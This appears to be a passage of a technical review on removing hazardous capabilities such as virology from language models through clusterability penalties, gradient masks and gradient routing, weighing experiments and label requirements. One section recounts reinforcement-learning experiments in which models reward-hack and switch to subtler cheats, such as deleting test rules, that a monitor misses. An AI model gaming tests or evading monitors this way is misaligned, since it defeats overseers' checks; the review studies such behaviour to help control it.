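Here L is the cross-entropy on the current batch, C is clusterability, η is the learning rate and λ sets the importance of clusterability. The mask m is 1 for weights the batch may change and 0 for the rest. It can follow Shilov and colleagues' rules for forget, retain and unlabelled data.

The mask designates the reserved cluster to hold the hazardous capability, and the clusterability term keeps the connections between clusters weak, so that deleting the reserved cluster damages the rest of the network less. Labelled retain data already train the other clusters to work without the reserved one, which is off for those examples, but a developer may have few such labels. Unlabelled data run through the whole network, so the other clusters could come to depend on the reserved one. The clusterability term discourages this dependence on every batch,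 labelled or not.

The two terms would sometimes work against each other. Virology builds on ordinary biology, so neurons in the reserved cluster need information from the other clusters, and the clusterability term weakens the connections that supply it. Take the small layer used earlier to illustrate clusterability, and reserve neurons 3 and 4 for virology. Rows are inputs and columns are outputs:

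```
2  1 | 0  1
1  2 | 1  0
-----+-----
0  0 | 2  1
0  0 | 1  2
```

Nothing flows from the virology inputs to the general outputs, so deleting the virology cluster leaves the general outputs unchanged. The only remaining cross-cluster weights carry general information into the virology cluster, and deletion would remove them anyway. Yet those weights lower C to 20/22, or 0.91, and the loss keeps pushing them towards zero.

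The clusterability term would probably weaken cross-cluster weights more than virology training strengthened them. Virology made up only about one token in 400 of the training data that Roland and colleagues assembled for their 800-million-parameter model. At that rate, the term would act on a cross-cluster weight hundreds of times for each virology batch that strengthened it. The reserved cluster would then have to learn its own version of basic biology, largely from a small number of virology papers, which would make the full model worse at virology. Basu and colleagues saw a similar conflict in k-means. When the labels did not match the groups that k-means would find on its own, holding the labels fixed produced clusters that were worse by the algorithm's own measure.

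One remedy is to penalise only the connections that lead out of the reserved cluster:

penalty = λ · Σ W²(reserved → other) / Σ W²

This would be zero for the layer above. It protects the retained clusters from deletion and lets the virology neurons use whatever the rest of the network has learned.

A small reserved cluster would also make the clusterability term less useful. Shilov and colleagues gave their biology module one sixty-fourth of the hidden neurons. If a developer divided a layer into a cluster of that size and one large cluster for everything else, random weights would already have a C of (63/64)² + (1/64)², or about 0.97, which leaves almost no room for improvement even though the two clusters are completely entangled. Dividing the penalty by the squared weights attached to the reserved cluster, instead of by all the squared weights in the layer, would avoid this.

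None of the experiments described so far trained a network with both a clusterability loss and gradient masks. The closest evidence comes from Cloud and colleagues' digit experiment, which needed both routing and penalties. Their penalties acted on activations in a small autoencoder, so the result may not carry over to penalties on a language model's weights. A fair test would be to train four models on the same data, one with the masks, one with the clusterability loss, one with both and one with neither, then delete the same cluster from each and compare their losses on forget and retain data.

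## Does a clusterability penalty decide where a capability goes?

Without masks or labels, the clusterability objective does not tie virology to a particular cluster, because swapping equal clusters leaves the objective unchanged. It is harder to tell whether the penalty gathers virology into any single cluster.

### Swapping two clusters

Suppose a network has two clusters of the same size, A, which handles virology, and B, which handles cooking. We can exchange them by moving each neuron in A, along with its incoming and outgoing weights, to a position in B in the same layer, and moving the neurons from B into A. A neuron's position in its layer doesn't affect what it computes, so the network gives the same output for every text and has the same cross-entropy. The exchange also doesn't change which weights are inside a cluster and which cross between clusters, so C is the same too.

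The total loss is therefore the same whether virology is in A or B, however large λ is. With four equal clusters, there are 24 ways to arrange the same contents, all with the same loss.

Training from random weights doesn't determine which cluster will learn virology either. Every cluster's starting weights come from the same distribution, and the training algorithm updates them all by the same rule, so each cluster is equally likely to become the one for virology. With four clusters, a developer who named the cluster in advance would be right one time in four. If training starts from a finished model, as it did with Pythia, the clusters already differ, but the developer would need virology examples to find out how.

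A gradient mask breaks the symmetry because it depends on a neuron's position. With the mask, training on virology papers updates the neurons in A but not those in B, whatever the two clusters contain at the time.

Without a mask, small accidents early in training can determine which module learns what. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens when a router picks a module for each input. In its example, the data points are scattered around two straight lines, and three modules each start as a different line. The router more often picks the module that happens to start closest to the data, so that module gets more training and improves, which leads the router to pick it even more often. Eventually that module handles all the points and settles on a poor compromise between the two lines,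 while the others go unused.

Rossigneux and Haroun describe the same feedback in competing blocks of neurons, which is why they reward even use of the blocks. Exchanging two blocks leaves this reward unchanged too, so it does not determine which block handles which class of image. A network with only a clusterability penalty has no router to produce this feedback, but its starting weights are just as arbitrary.

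### Copies in several clusters

The symmetry would be harmless if virology always ended up in one cluster, because the developer could look for that cluster afterwards. A toy model with two clusters and a single hazardous feature illustrates that a perfect C doesn't guarantee virology will end up in one cluster.

Let x be the strength of the hazardous feature in a text, and suppose that each cluster has its own copy of it. The first cluster passes on a share s of the feature and the second passes on the rest, so the network's output is

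y = s·x + (1 − s)·x = x

The weight matrix for this layer has one row and one column for each cluster:

```
s    0
0   1−s
```

No weight crosses the boundary, so the squared weight inside the clusters equals the total, and C is 1 for every s. The task loss is also the same for every s, because y is always x. But if the developer deletes the first cluster, the remaining output is (1 − s)·x. At s = 1 the hazard disappears, at s = 0.5 half of it remains, and at s = 0 the deletion has no effect. The half that remains at s = 0.5 may be worth more than half the capability to an attacker, who could restore the whole by doubling one weight.

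Other parts of ordinary training could determine s, but they don't reliably help with removal. Weight decay on this layer adds a penalty proportional to

s² + (1 − s)²

This is 1 if one cluster supplies everything and 0.5 if the two share equally, so weight decay favours an even split. That result depends on penalising only one layer. If each copy passes through two weights in a row and weight decay covers both, the smallest penalty for supplying a share s is 2s, so the total is 2 for every split. With three weights in a row, the total is 3 if one cluster supplies everything and about 3.8 if they share equally, so weight decay favours gathering the feature in one cluster. None of this depends on C or determines which cluster supplies more of the feature.

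The starting weights matter as well. Suppose that nothing penalises the weights, and training adjusts them until they add up to 1. Both copies carry the same signal, so both weights receive the same gradient and grow by the same amount, unless a mask freezes one of them:

| Training | First cluster's final weight | Second cluster's final weight | Left after deleting the first cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
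| Both start at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Start at 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Both start at 0.1, mask freezes the second | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |

C is 1 in every row. The mask leaves the second cluster's initial 0.1 in place, so it doesn't remove the hazard completely, but it makes the first cluster learn everything else.

Large networks may well contain such copies. Both virology and general medicine require some knowledge of how viruses enter cells. If the two subjects were in different clusters with no connections between them, each cluster would need its own copy of that knowledge. The penalty weakens the connections that would let clusters share a feature, so it could lead the network to duplicate the feature instead.

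### A theorem about unlabelled data

Researchers had a similar problem when they tried to train networks without labels to produce disentangled descriptions of images, in which each underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position, has its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such descriptions without labels is impossible in general unless the method has suitable assumptions built in.

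Let z be a list of two or more independent factors behind the data. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j

almost everywhere. In other words, changing any one of the original factors changes every coordinate of f(z).

Suppose that size and brightness are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered at zero. Rotating them gives (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2, which are also independent and follow that curve. A method trained only on the images cannot determine which pair generated them, and a representation that separates the factors in one pair mixes those in the other. Locatello and colleagues show that the same problem arises with other distributions.

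The theorem doesn't prove that clusterability penalties fail, because it covers methods that use only the data to recover the factors behind it, while a clusterability penalty works alongside a task loss and applies to particular groups of neurons. Mixing the signals of two clusters by a rotation would usually create weights between them and lower C, so the penalty rules out some of the mixtures in the theorem, but not exchanged clusters or copies. The same form of argument still applies when two arrangements have the same score, since something other than the objective must then determine which one the network learns.

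Locatello and colleagues also stress that a task that is impossible in general can still be feasible on real data if the data's structure matches the method's assumptions. The data had such a structure in Qian and colleagues' experiment with four unrelated functions.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets, using 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random seed. If clusterability penalties behave the same way, the random seed could determine whether a training run produces a virology cluster that a developer can usefully remove.

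Each of these methods encodes an image as a small cloud of possible codes, and stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of codes drawn from the clouds less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the centre of the cloud as the image's description, and for most methods the coordinates of the centres became more correlated. Likewise, a network could reach a C near 1 without having its subjects in separate clusters.

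### Finding the cluster after training

Someone who favours label-free training could reply that the developer doesn't need to choose a cluster in advance. If virology is concentrated in one cluster, the developer can find it with a few labelled questions and the ON and OFF interventions described earlier. This is a good reply to the symmetry argument, because it doesn't matter whether the cluster to delete is the third or the seventh.

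The reply doesn't address copies, though. Developers can use labelled questions to discover that virology is spread over several clusters, but not to gather it into one. They would have to train again and hope for a better result. They would also need labelled questions to check each attempt, because Locatello and colleagues found no score that could reliably identify the good runs without labels.

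Showing that the penalty gathers a capability also requires a comparison with a network trained without it, because any division of a network into blocks may produce some that matter more for one task than for another. Golechha and colleagues therefore divided unpenalised networks into blocks as well, and ran the same interventions on both kinds of network.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, clusters specialised in particular classes with or without the penalty, so the penalty apparently didn't cause this. The penalty did produce smaller circuits, but a small circuit can still run through several clusters.

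Golechha and colleagues noticed that one cluster, which had mainly learned to recognise ships, also helped with aeroplanes and birds. They tentatively suggest that this is because all three have a pointed front end. If so, clusters may form around visual features shared by several of the categories people care about. A cluster that contains virology could likewise be necessary for some unrelated subject, and the developer would discover this only by testing a wide range of subjects after the deletion.

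The results for Gemma-1B are closer to the developer's problem, because the subjects were categories of chemistry question. Golechha and colleagues found hardly any specialisation by category, with or without the penalty. They suggest that clusters specialise only where the features needed for a task are in one place. If so, a penalty on connections would help most where the network had already separated the subjects.

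The GPT-2 results are hard to interpret because the paper describes one of its graphs in two opposite ways. According to the main text, the graph counts how many of the four clusters can predict each test item correctly when run alone. Most items in the penalised model would then depend on one or two particular clusters, while many items in the unpenalised model could be predicted by any of three or four. According to the appendix, the graph counts the clusters that fail, which would mean that the penalised model has several interchangeable clusters for many items.

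On the main text's reading the penalty removed spare copies of an ability, and on the appendix's reading it created them.

The main text's reading seems more likely. The appendix also reports that about 1 per cent of items in the penalised model relied on all four clusters, against about 30 per cent in the unpenalised model. Its reading requires that 1 per cent to be the only items that no single cluster could handle alone. But as noted earlier, this was true of about 80 per cent of items in penalised GPT-2, so the appendix's reading can hardly be right if both figures describe the same set-up. Even if the penalty did reduce copying, the 80 per cent figure suggests that a typical prediction draws on several clusters. The items were also ordinary Wikipedia passages that weren't sorted by subject, so they don't show whether any subject gathers in one cluster.

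Golechha and colleagues say that their clusters may specialise at a level of detail they did not examine, and that their measure of modularity may operate at the wrong level. Each cluster is a quarter of a layer, which is very large compared with a single hazardous subject, and "organic chemistry" may not match the way a model divides up chemistry. Smaller clusters would let the developer delete a subject more precisely, but the subject could also spread across more of them. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't support the reply until someone finds a level at which virology gathers in one cluster.

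Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version of their network that kept all the blocks running during training and selected a single block only afterward. Different blocks still responded most strongly to different classes, but they relied on each other and did not work well alone. A developer who looked for the neurons that respond most to virology papers could similarly find a clear set of neurons that does not work separately from the rest of the network.

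Neither team taught a network a hazardous subject under a clusterability penalty and then deleted the cluster that held it, which would test the reply directly. Experimenters would train a language model with the penalty on text that includes virology, use labelled questions to find the cluster whose deletion most reduces virology performance, and delete it. They would then do the same with the best block of an unpenalised model, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. The other relevant experiments, by Béna and Goodman, Mittal and colleagues, and Wang and Lei, used no clusterability penalty, so they give only indirect evidence.

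### How much separation specialisation takes

Béna and Goodman's experiments with pairs of digits show how weak the connections may have to be. The original version, in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used much the same task as the 2025 experiments described earlier, but each module had 100 neurons.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

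- They retrained only the final connections of a module, through a bottleneck of five neurons, and tested how well it could then name each digit.
- They searched for the 5 per cent of the network's weights that were best at naming one digit, and checked which module those weights were in.
- They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activity remained.

For each measure, they compared a module's result on its own digit with its result on its neighbour's:

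specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

This is 1 for complete specialisation and 0 if the module treats both digits alike.

With the bottleneck and the activity measure, specialisation began to rise only when Q, the measure of structural modularity, was above 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. At that point, fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were active. In the search for the best weights, specialisation rose gradually from the start, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4. Béna and Goodman conclude that a network with a Q of 0.35 may have little or no specialisation.

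One can translate these figures into clusterability. If every active connection has the same strength, the share of squared weight inside the two modules is 1/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of connections between the modules that are active. This gives

Q = C − 0.5

so a Q of 0.49 corresponds to a C of 0.99. Golechha and colleagues reached 0.98 with two clusters in Pythia. By this standard, even their highly clustered language model would be below the point where two of the three measures began to rise. The comparison is rough, since the digit networks are tiny and process their input in repeated steps, and real weights vary in strength. But it is a reason to be careful with a C that looks almost perfect.

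In their later paper, Béna and Goodman varied the conditions to see what encourages specialisation. Smaller modules and fewer connections between them both helped. When each module received both digits, specialisation was much weaker, and it appeared mainly when each module was too small to recognise both digits alone. The clusters in a language model similarly tend to have access to the same text. But a language model has far more to learn than ten digits, so its neurons may still be scarce.

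Modules also specialised more when one received digits and the other received letters. Béna and Goodman's explanation is that learning to recognise digits helps less with letters than with more digits. Virology and general biology are more like two sets of digits, because what a network learns about one helps with the other.

For designers who want specialised modules, Béna and Goodman recommend either extremely sparse connections or, "perhaps better", some other method of inducing specialisation.

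### Learning the assignment or being given it

The digit experiments fixed the connections and left the modules to divide the work. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested how well training finds the right division of work when a perfect one exists. They generated artificial data from between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest version, an example consists of two random inputs and a rule number c, and the correct answer is

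y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

where every rule has its own constants. Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, so the ideal network would use one module per rule.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four kinds:

| Network | How it combines its modules |
|---|---|
| Single network | It has no modules |
| Fully learned | Training sets each module's contribution, using the whole input |
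| Learned from the rule number | Training sets each module's contribution, using only the rule number |
| Given assignment | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

The networks with a given assignment did best in most comparisons. Fully learned modular networks generally beat the single network, but often only by a small margin, and they specialised less well as the number of rules grew. Using only the rule number helped slightly, but the networks that did so still did not learn to keep the rules apart, even though they received the correct label for every example. A label seems to help much more when it controls which module learns from an example than when it is just another input.

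The specialisation measure in these tests allowed modules to be matched to rules after training. Mittal and colleagues recorded how much each module contributed to each rule, then compared this with the nearest perfect assignment, in any order. A network that used module 3 for rule 1 and module 1 for rule 3 would score as well as one whose module and rule numbers matched. The learned networks still fell well short of perfect specialisation. In one, module 3 never ran and module 4 handled two rules, so deleting module 4 to remove one rule would also have removed the other.

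Mittal and colleagues used generic, untuned training settings, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. They conclude that modular networks need further built-in assumptions to specialise properly. EMO's document pools, which led to experts for broad subjects, are one such assumption. A clusterability penalty could be another, but in tests by Golechha and colleagues, the clusters it produced were no more specialised than arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network.

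A recent experiment tests a given assignment on real images and text. Wang and Lei (2026), in *SpecDrop*, split part of a network into parallel branches and assigned every category of data to a branch before training. All branches process every example, but the assigned branch counts for more:

output = Σ pₖ · hₖ / S

Here hₖ is the output of branch k, and pₖ is its weight, which is p_a for the assigned branch and a smaller number, p_i, for every other branch. S is the sum of the weights. Wang and Lei grouped the photographs in CIFAR-100 into 20 categories and used 20 branches, with p_a = 0.7 and p_i = 0.3. S is then 0.7 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.4, so the assigned branch has 10.9 per cent of the total weight and each of the others has 4.7 per cent.

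After training, they deleted the branches one at a time and noted which deletion did most damage to each category. The table gives the percentage of categories for which this was the assigned branch:

| Data | With the assignment | Same network, all branches equal | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 20 categories | 68.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet photographs, 46 categories | 100.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
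| General text, 7 domains | 94.4 | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Instructions, 20 groups of tasks | 22.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The scores for networks with equal branches are not evidence that the branches failed to specialise. By the symmetry argument, nothing ties a category to the branch the researchers intended for it, so even perfectly specialised branches would match the intended assignment only by chance. Wang and Lei also mapped the damage from every branch to every category. These maps are better evidence, and Wang and Lei report no specialisation in them.

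The result for general text, from a language model with 30 million parameters, is the most relevant to virology. Routing by domain did not improve the model's predictions. Wang and Lei attribute this to the domains not being clean categories, because more than half of the 512-token passages covered more than one topic. But the branches still specialised. Removal only requires that deleting a branch damages the intended domain without damaging the others, even if routing does not improve the full model.

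The assignment had much less effect in the experiment with instructions, and the score varied widely between random seeds. The branches in that experiment were small adapters on a pretrained language model of about a billion parameters. Wang and Lei think their 20 groups of tasks did not match the real structure of the data. Much of the relevant knowledge was probably also in the pretrained model already, where training could not change it.

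SpecDrop determines which branch matters most for a category, but it does not confine the category to that branch. Other things being equal, a photograph's effect on each of the other 19 branches of the CIFAR-100 network is 43 per cent (0.3/0.7) as large as its effect on its own branch. In one training run, a category was only 1.87 times as sensitive to losing its own branch as to losing another.

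Setting p_i to 0 stops this leakage, because each photograph then changes only its own branch and the layers that all branches share. But accuracy fell to 57.7 per cent, below the 63.1 per cent of the network with equal branches. When Wang and Lei added a branch that runs for every photograph, accuracy rose to about 77 per cent. This branch resembles GRAM's shared core and has the same drawback for removal, because it can learn the category too.

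## How many labels does targeted removal need, and when?

Routing depends on labels, so one would expect it to suffer from the same mistakes as data filtering. A classifier misses some hazardous virology papers, flags some harmless ones, and can't recognise a hazard that nobody has specified. Shilov and colleagues report that when the hazardous-biology classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

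If unlabeled virology papers change every weight in the network, deleting the module will not remove what the network learned from them, so routing would need labels on nearly all such papers. Advocates of routing reply that the module tends to learn from the unlabeled papers too, an effect they call absorption.

### How absorption would work

Cloud and colleagues proposed the explanation. Labelled virology papers train neurons in the module to help predict virology. These neurons are also active when the network processes an unlabelled virology paper, so the network already predicts that paper fairly well. The remaining error is small, so training on the paper does little to teach the rest of the network to predict virology.

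A toy calculation shows how this could arise from ordinary training. Suppose that the module and the core each supply part of one virology feature, and that the two parts should add up to 1. Labelled examples change only the module, while unlabelled examples change both. In the simplest version, each part is a single weight that starts at 0.01. In a more realistic version, each part is the product of two weights that start at 0.1, as when a signal passes through two layers. The gradient for one of these weights is proportional to the other, so the stronger part grows faster. If f is the share of examples with labels, then

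growth of each module weight ∝ error × the other module weight

growth of each core weight ∝ (1 − f) × error × the other core weight

Training continues until the error is zero. The table gives the part of the feature that remains after the developer deletes the module, and compares it with a filtered model that trains only on the unlabelled examples:

| Share labelled | Routing, one weight each | Routing, two weights each | Filtering |
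|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 45% | 30% | 100% |
| 50% | 34% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 80% | 17% | 2.5% | 100% |

The filtered model learns the whole feature because the missed examples still require it and no module supplies it. With routing, even a modest share of labels gives the module a head start, which compounds when there are two layers. But we can't use this calculation to estimate the size of the effect in a language model, because the module and the core are equally large in this example, whereas real modules are small and virology involves many features.

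Absorption also requires the module to run on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested a version of DEMix in which one expert handled labelled forget stories and another handled everything else, including unlabelled forget stories. Unless every forget story had a label, deleting the first expert improved the model's predictions of forget stories. That expert had trained on too few stories to be useful, and it was never active on the unlabelled ones, so it could not absorb anything from them.

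Two of their other experiments suggest that routing can affect more than the labelled examples. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California". This confined what the model learned from predicting that word to one of the many numbers that represent each token between layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that number included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. Related words often have similar representations in ordinary models too, so this is weak evidence about where the learning happened.

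The other is the experiment with 20 virology tokens described earlier. Leaving those tokens out of the score only lowered the final rise in loss on hazardous biology from 0.182 to 0.171, so most of the damage was to words without labels.

### Experiments with missing labels

The first direct test used the children's stories about forests. Cloud and colleagues hid the labels of a varying share of these stories and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. They trained at least five models for each setting. Whenever some labels were missing, their routing procedure raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. However, routing also made the models worse at predicting the other stories.

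Shilov and colleagues ran a more controlled test on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They trained a 64-million-parameter model and moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few Spanish stories. When 1 per cent were missing labels, their method, SGTM, removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. But its English was only about as good as that of a model 80 per cent of the way through training with a filter that caught 99 per cent of the Spanish stories.

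They also measured how much the model learned from the missed Spanish after deletion of the module:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was therefore 0.7 per cent, whereas for a filtered model it is 100 per cent by definition. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent until more than 40 per cent of the Spanish lacked labels.

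Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues note that research on data poisoning suggests the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, a filter would have to become more accurate to give a larger model the same protection, while routing might not need to. But the largest model tested was tiny by current standards, and Spanish is an easy target because many of its words never appear in English, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology.

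Labels can also mark harmless text as hazardous by mistake. Filtering discards that text, and routing confines what the network learns from it to a module that the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at nearly every setting where the classifier missed some of it, and the advantage was particularly large when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent. When the classifier caught all the Spanish, filtering removed it just as well. SGTM left the network worse at English than filtering did in most settings, though the gap was smaller when the classifier was poor.

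These tests did not include Spanish that the classifier had confidently labelled as English. In SGTM, that mistake should be worse than a missing label, because the module is off for labelled retain data and a virology paper in that set would train only the core. It is therefore sensible to label a document as harmless only when the classifier is confident and to leave doubtful ones unlabelled, which is how Shilov and colleagues define their three categories.

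### Weak and strict filters on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also tested a real classifier, using the 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The classifier scored each article on 64 topics, and they kept only the highest-scoring topic. An article on a drug could therefore count as medicine even if much of it was biology.

They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the compute with which an ordinary model would predict each subject equally well, as a percentage of a full training run:

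| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Strict filter | 4 | 33 | 115 |
| SGTM | 1 | 62 | 95 |

The filters score above 100 on other subjects because the filtered models spent the saved compute on more text about them.

SGTM is clearly better than the strict filter for a developer who wants to remove biology and keep medicine. The comparison with the weak filter is less clear, because SGTM removes slightly more biology but leaves the model much worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues point out that SGTM had learned less biology by the time it reached any given level of performance on the retained subjects. But a developer chooses between finished models, and many would accept a biology score of 5 instead of 1 to keep nearly all the medicine. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge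 that filtering may look practical in this test, but they expect it to do worse in frontier models, which could learn a good deal from the few documents that a filter misses.

The test would also largely miss biology knowledge that appears mainly in medical articles, because the same classifier chose the biology articles used for scoring.

### Removing half the labels

Roland and colleagues report the clearest result on the developer's own problem. They trained 400-million-parameter models on general text and the same four removable domains as before, and hid half the labels. When a batch had no label, GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text. To get good results, the researchers also had to shrink GRAM's modules from 10 per cent to 1.25 per cent of the width of an ordinary MLP.

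With all four domains removed, the compute ratios were as follows:

| Method | General text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | not stated | 0.85 |

These are averages over three runs. GRAM removed far more than the other two methods and was only slightly worse than filtering on general text.

Filtering loses its lead because a model can still learn most of the subject from the half of the virology papers that the filter misses. The first papers a model trains on cover most of the common terms and facts, and later ones add progressively less. LoRA fails for the same reason, since its base model trains on the unlabelled virology before the developer freezes it.

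Labelled virology text also updated GRAM's core in half of the batches, so the core could learn from about three quarters of the virology text, while the filtered model trained on only half. Yet the core did worse on virology than the filtered model once the modules were removed, so the presence of the modules must have made a difference. Either the core learned less because the modules were already supplying the knowledge, which would count as absorption, or it learned to rely on them and could no longer use all of what it knew, which would not.

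### Whether absorption is the explanation

The experiments so far show that routing removes more than filtering when some labels are missing. Absorption is a hypothesis about why. Shilov and colleagues tested it by switching off all masking in a trained SGTM model and measuring the size of the gradient that each Spanish or English story produced, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories mainly affected the module, and the module received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

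This shows that a specialised module attracts similar examples even without a mask. But that model was trained with perfect labels, and the measurements were taken only once, after training. They don't show that the module attracts missed examples during training, when some labels are absent and it has only begun to specialise. The results for the rest of the network also fit the hypothesis poorly, because Spanish produced gradients there almost as large as English did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size.

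In the newest work on routing, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of the original explanation and separate two effects that it combined. The module may improve the network's predictions on missed examples, which shrinks the updates to every other part of the network. They call this inoculation, and use absorption only for the possibility that the module also takes a larger share of each update. The toy calculation above includes both effects. In exploratory experiments with small models, they did not find the strong gradient separation that Shilov and colleagues reported, and they describe their own evidence for absorption as weak. Roland and colleagues attribute the half-label result to absorption but say they have not investigated it directly.

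A developer can use routing without knowing why it works. But the mechanism matters for predicting when routing will fail, especially when the missing labels follow a pattern.

### Errors with a pattern

Cloud, Shilov, Roland and their colleagues all hid labels regardless of the examples' content, except in the Wikipedia test. The labelled papers are then a representative sample of virology, so a module that learns from them will probably recognise the unlabelled virology papers too.

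Real classifiers make less convenient mistakes. One might reliably flag journal articles but miss every laboratory protocol posted on a forum. If the protocols contain knowledge that the articles lack, the module never learns it from a labelled example. That knowledge belongs in the toy calculation's 0 per cent row, however many articles are labelled. A small module would absorb even less of it than the 50 per cent shown there. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

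Ward and colleagues studied such errors in a different setting, reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Models often find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. In these experiments, a monitor flagged some forms of this cheating but never others. Their method, GRAFT, lets flagged answers change only a removable adapter, while other answers change both that adapter and a permanent one.

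In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code and a test for that code. It could cheat by submitting a test that always passes, which the monitor caught every time, or in subtler ways that the monitor missed. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model switched to a subtler method, deleting a rule from the test in about 26 per cent of attempts. With GRAFT, deleting the removable adapter eliminated nearly all cheating.

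This is a good result for controlling behaviour, but it offers little reassurance about missed virology papers. During GRAFT training, the model earned its reward through the easy cheat and never adopted the others, so there was almost no unflagged cheating for the adapter to absorb. By contrast, the missed papers are in the training corpus regardless of what the model does.

Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments are closer to the problem. In one of six toy tasks, a model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. It earned extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite", and the monitor missed only "indeed". Across the six tasks, penalties and filtering produced models that cheated almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT reduced both detected and missed cheating, even in tasks where the missed kind continued throughout training. But "indeed" and "actually"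 have similar functions in a sentence, so an adapter that learns one is likely to help with the other. A forum protocol may have much less in common with a journal article. Ward and colleagues say that GRAFT can fail when what the adapter learns from flagged examples does not carry over to missed ones.

The Wikipedia test is the best evidence about knowledge because its labelling errors followed a pattern, with unlabelled biology appearing mostly in articles on neighbouring subjects. The SGTM model still learned less biology than a model trained with the weak filter, although the score could not capture all the biology in those articles. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model and one classifier.

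### A hazard named a year later

No classifier can label a hazard that nobody has thought of. Suppose that a year after training, experts discover that a body of research the developer had considered harmless could help someone make a weapon. The methods differ in what the developer needed to decide in advance and in what labels are still useful:

| Method | Fixed before training | Labels needed once someone names the hazard | Evidence for removing a hazard named later |
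|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM and GRAM | The hazard | None that help without further training | None, if the hazard has no module |
| REX | Nothing about the hazard | Millions of tokens of forget and retain data | Biology and cybersecurity in three models, mostly through a clean-up after deletion |
| Clusterability penalty | Number and size of clusters | Perhaps a few hundred test questions | None |
| EMO | Document boundaries | Possibly one question with worked examples | Tests kept the chosen experts but never deleted them |
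| NULLs | Sources of the data | A list of sources to remove | Strong for single articles, weak for topics that cut across sources |

Routing has no direct way to isolate a hazard that nobody labelled before training, but absorption might help if the new hazard is close to an old one. A module trained on labelled papers about influenza might also learn much of what the model knows about an unlisted virus. It could absorb useful knowledge in the same way, and deleting the module would remove that too. This may partly explain SGTM's low score on medicine, chemistry and the environment, since most articles on those subjects had no label and could change the biology module. A developer could also reserve modules for many broad subjects and hope that each later hazard falls inside one, but would then have to delete the whole subject to remove the hazard.

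REX is the only one of these methods designed to use labels that arrive after pretraining. It has also removed hazardous subjects, which the clusters and the document pools have not, though it did so mostly through unlearning. Jin and colleagues move the knowledge first, then put the new experts back for post-training, the stage that teaches a model to be a useful assistant. They delete the experts again before public release to limit the hazardous knowledge that post-training adds to the public version. A developer who followed this order for a hazard discovered after release would have to repeat the post-training.

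With clusters, EMO and NULLs, the developer needs only a few labels, and only when removing the hazard. But labels supplied then are too late to affect how the model stores it. NULLs can remove an article that nobody had thought of removing, but not knowledge shared by thousands of papers on a newly recognised hazard. None of the experiments with these three methods tested whether a hazardous subject chosen after training could be deleted.

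Nor can any of these methods help with copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

### What remains of the disagreement

Much of the argument over supervision is about how many labels are needed. Routing doesn't seem to need a label on every hazardous document, which supporters of label-free training rightly say is unrealistic. It worked with half the labels on realistic data, and with fewer in easier tests. Label-free methods also need some labelled examples to find what to delete. If the developer can name the hazard before training, whether the labels are enough probably depends more on whether they cover every kind of hazardous document than on their number.

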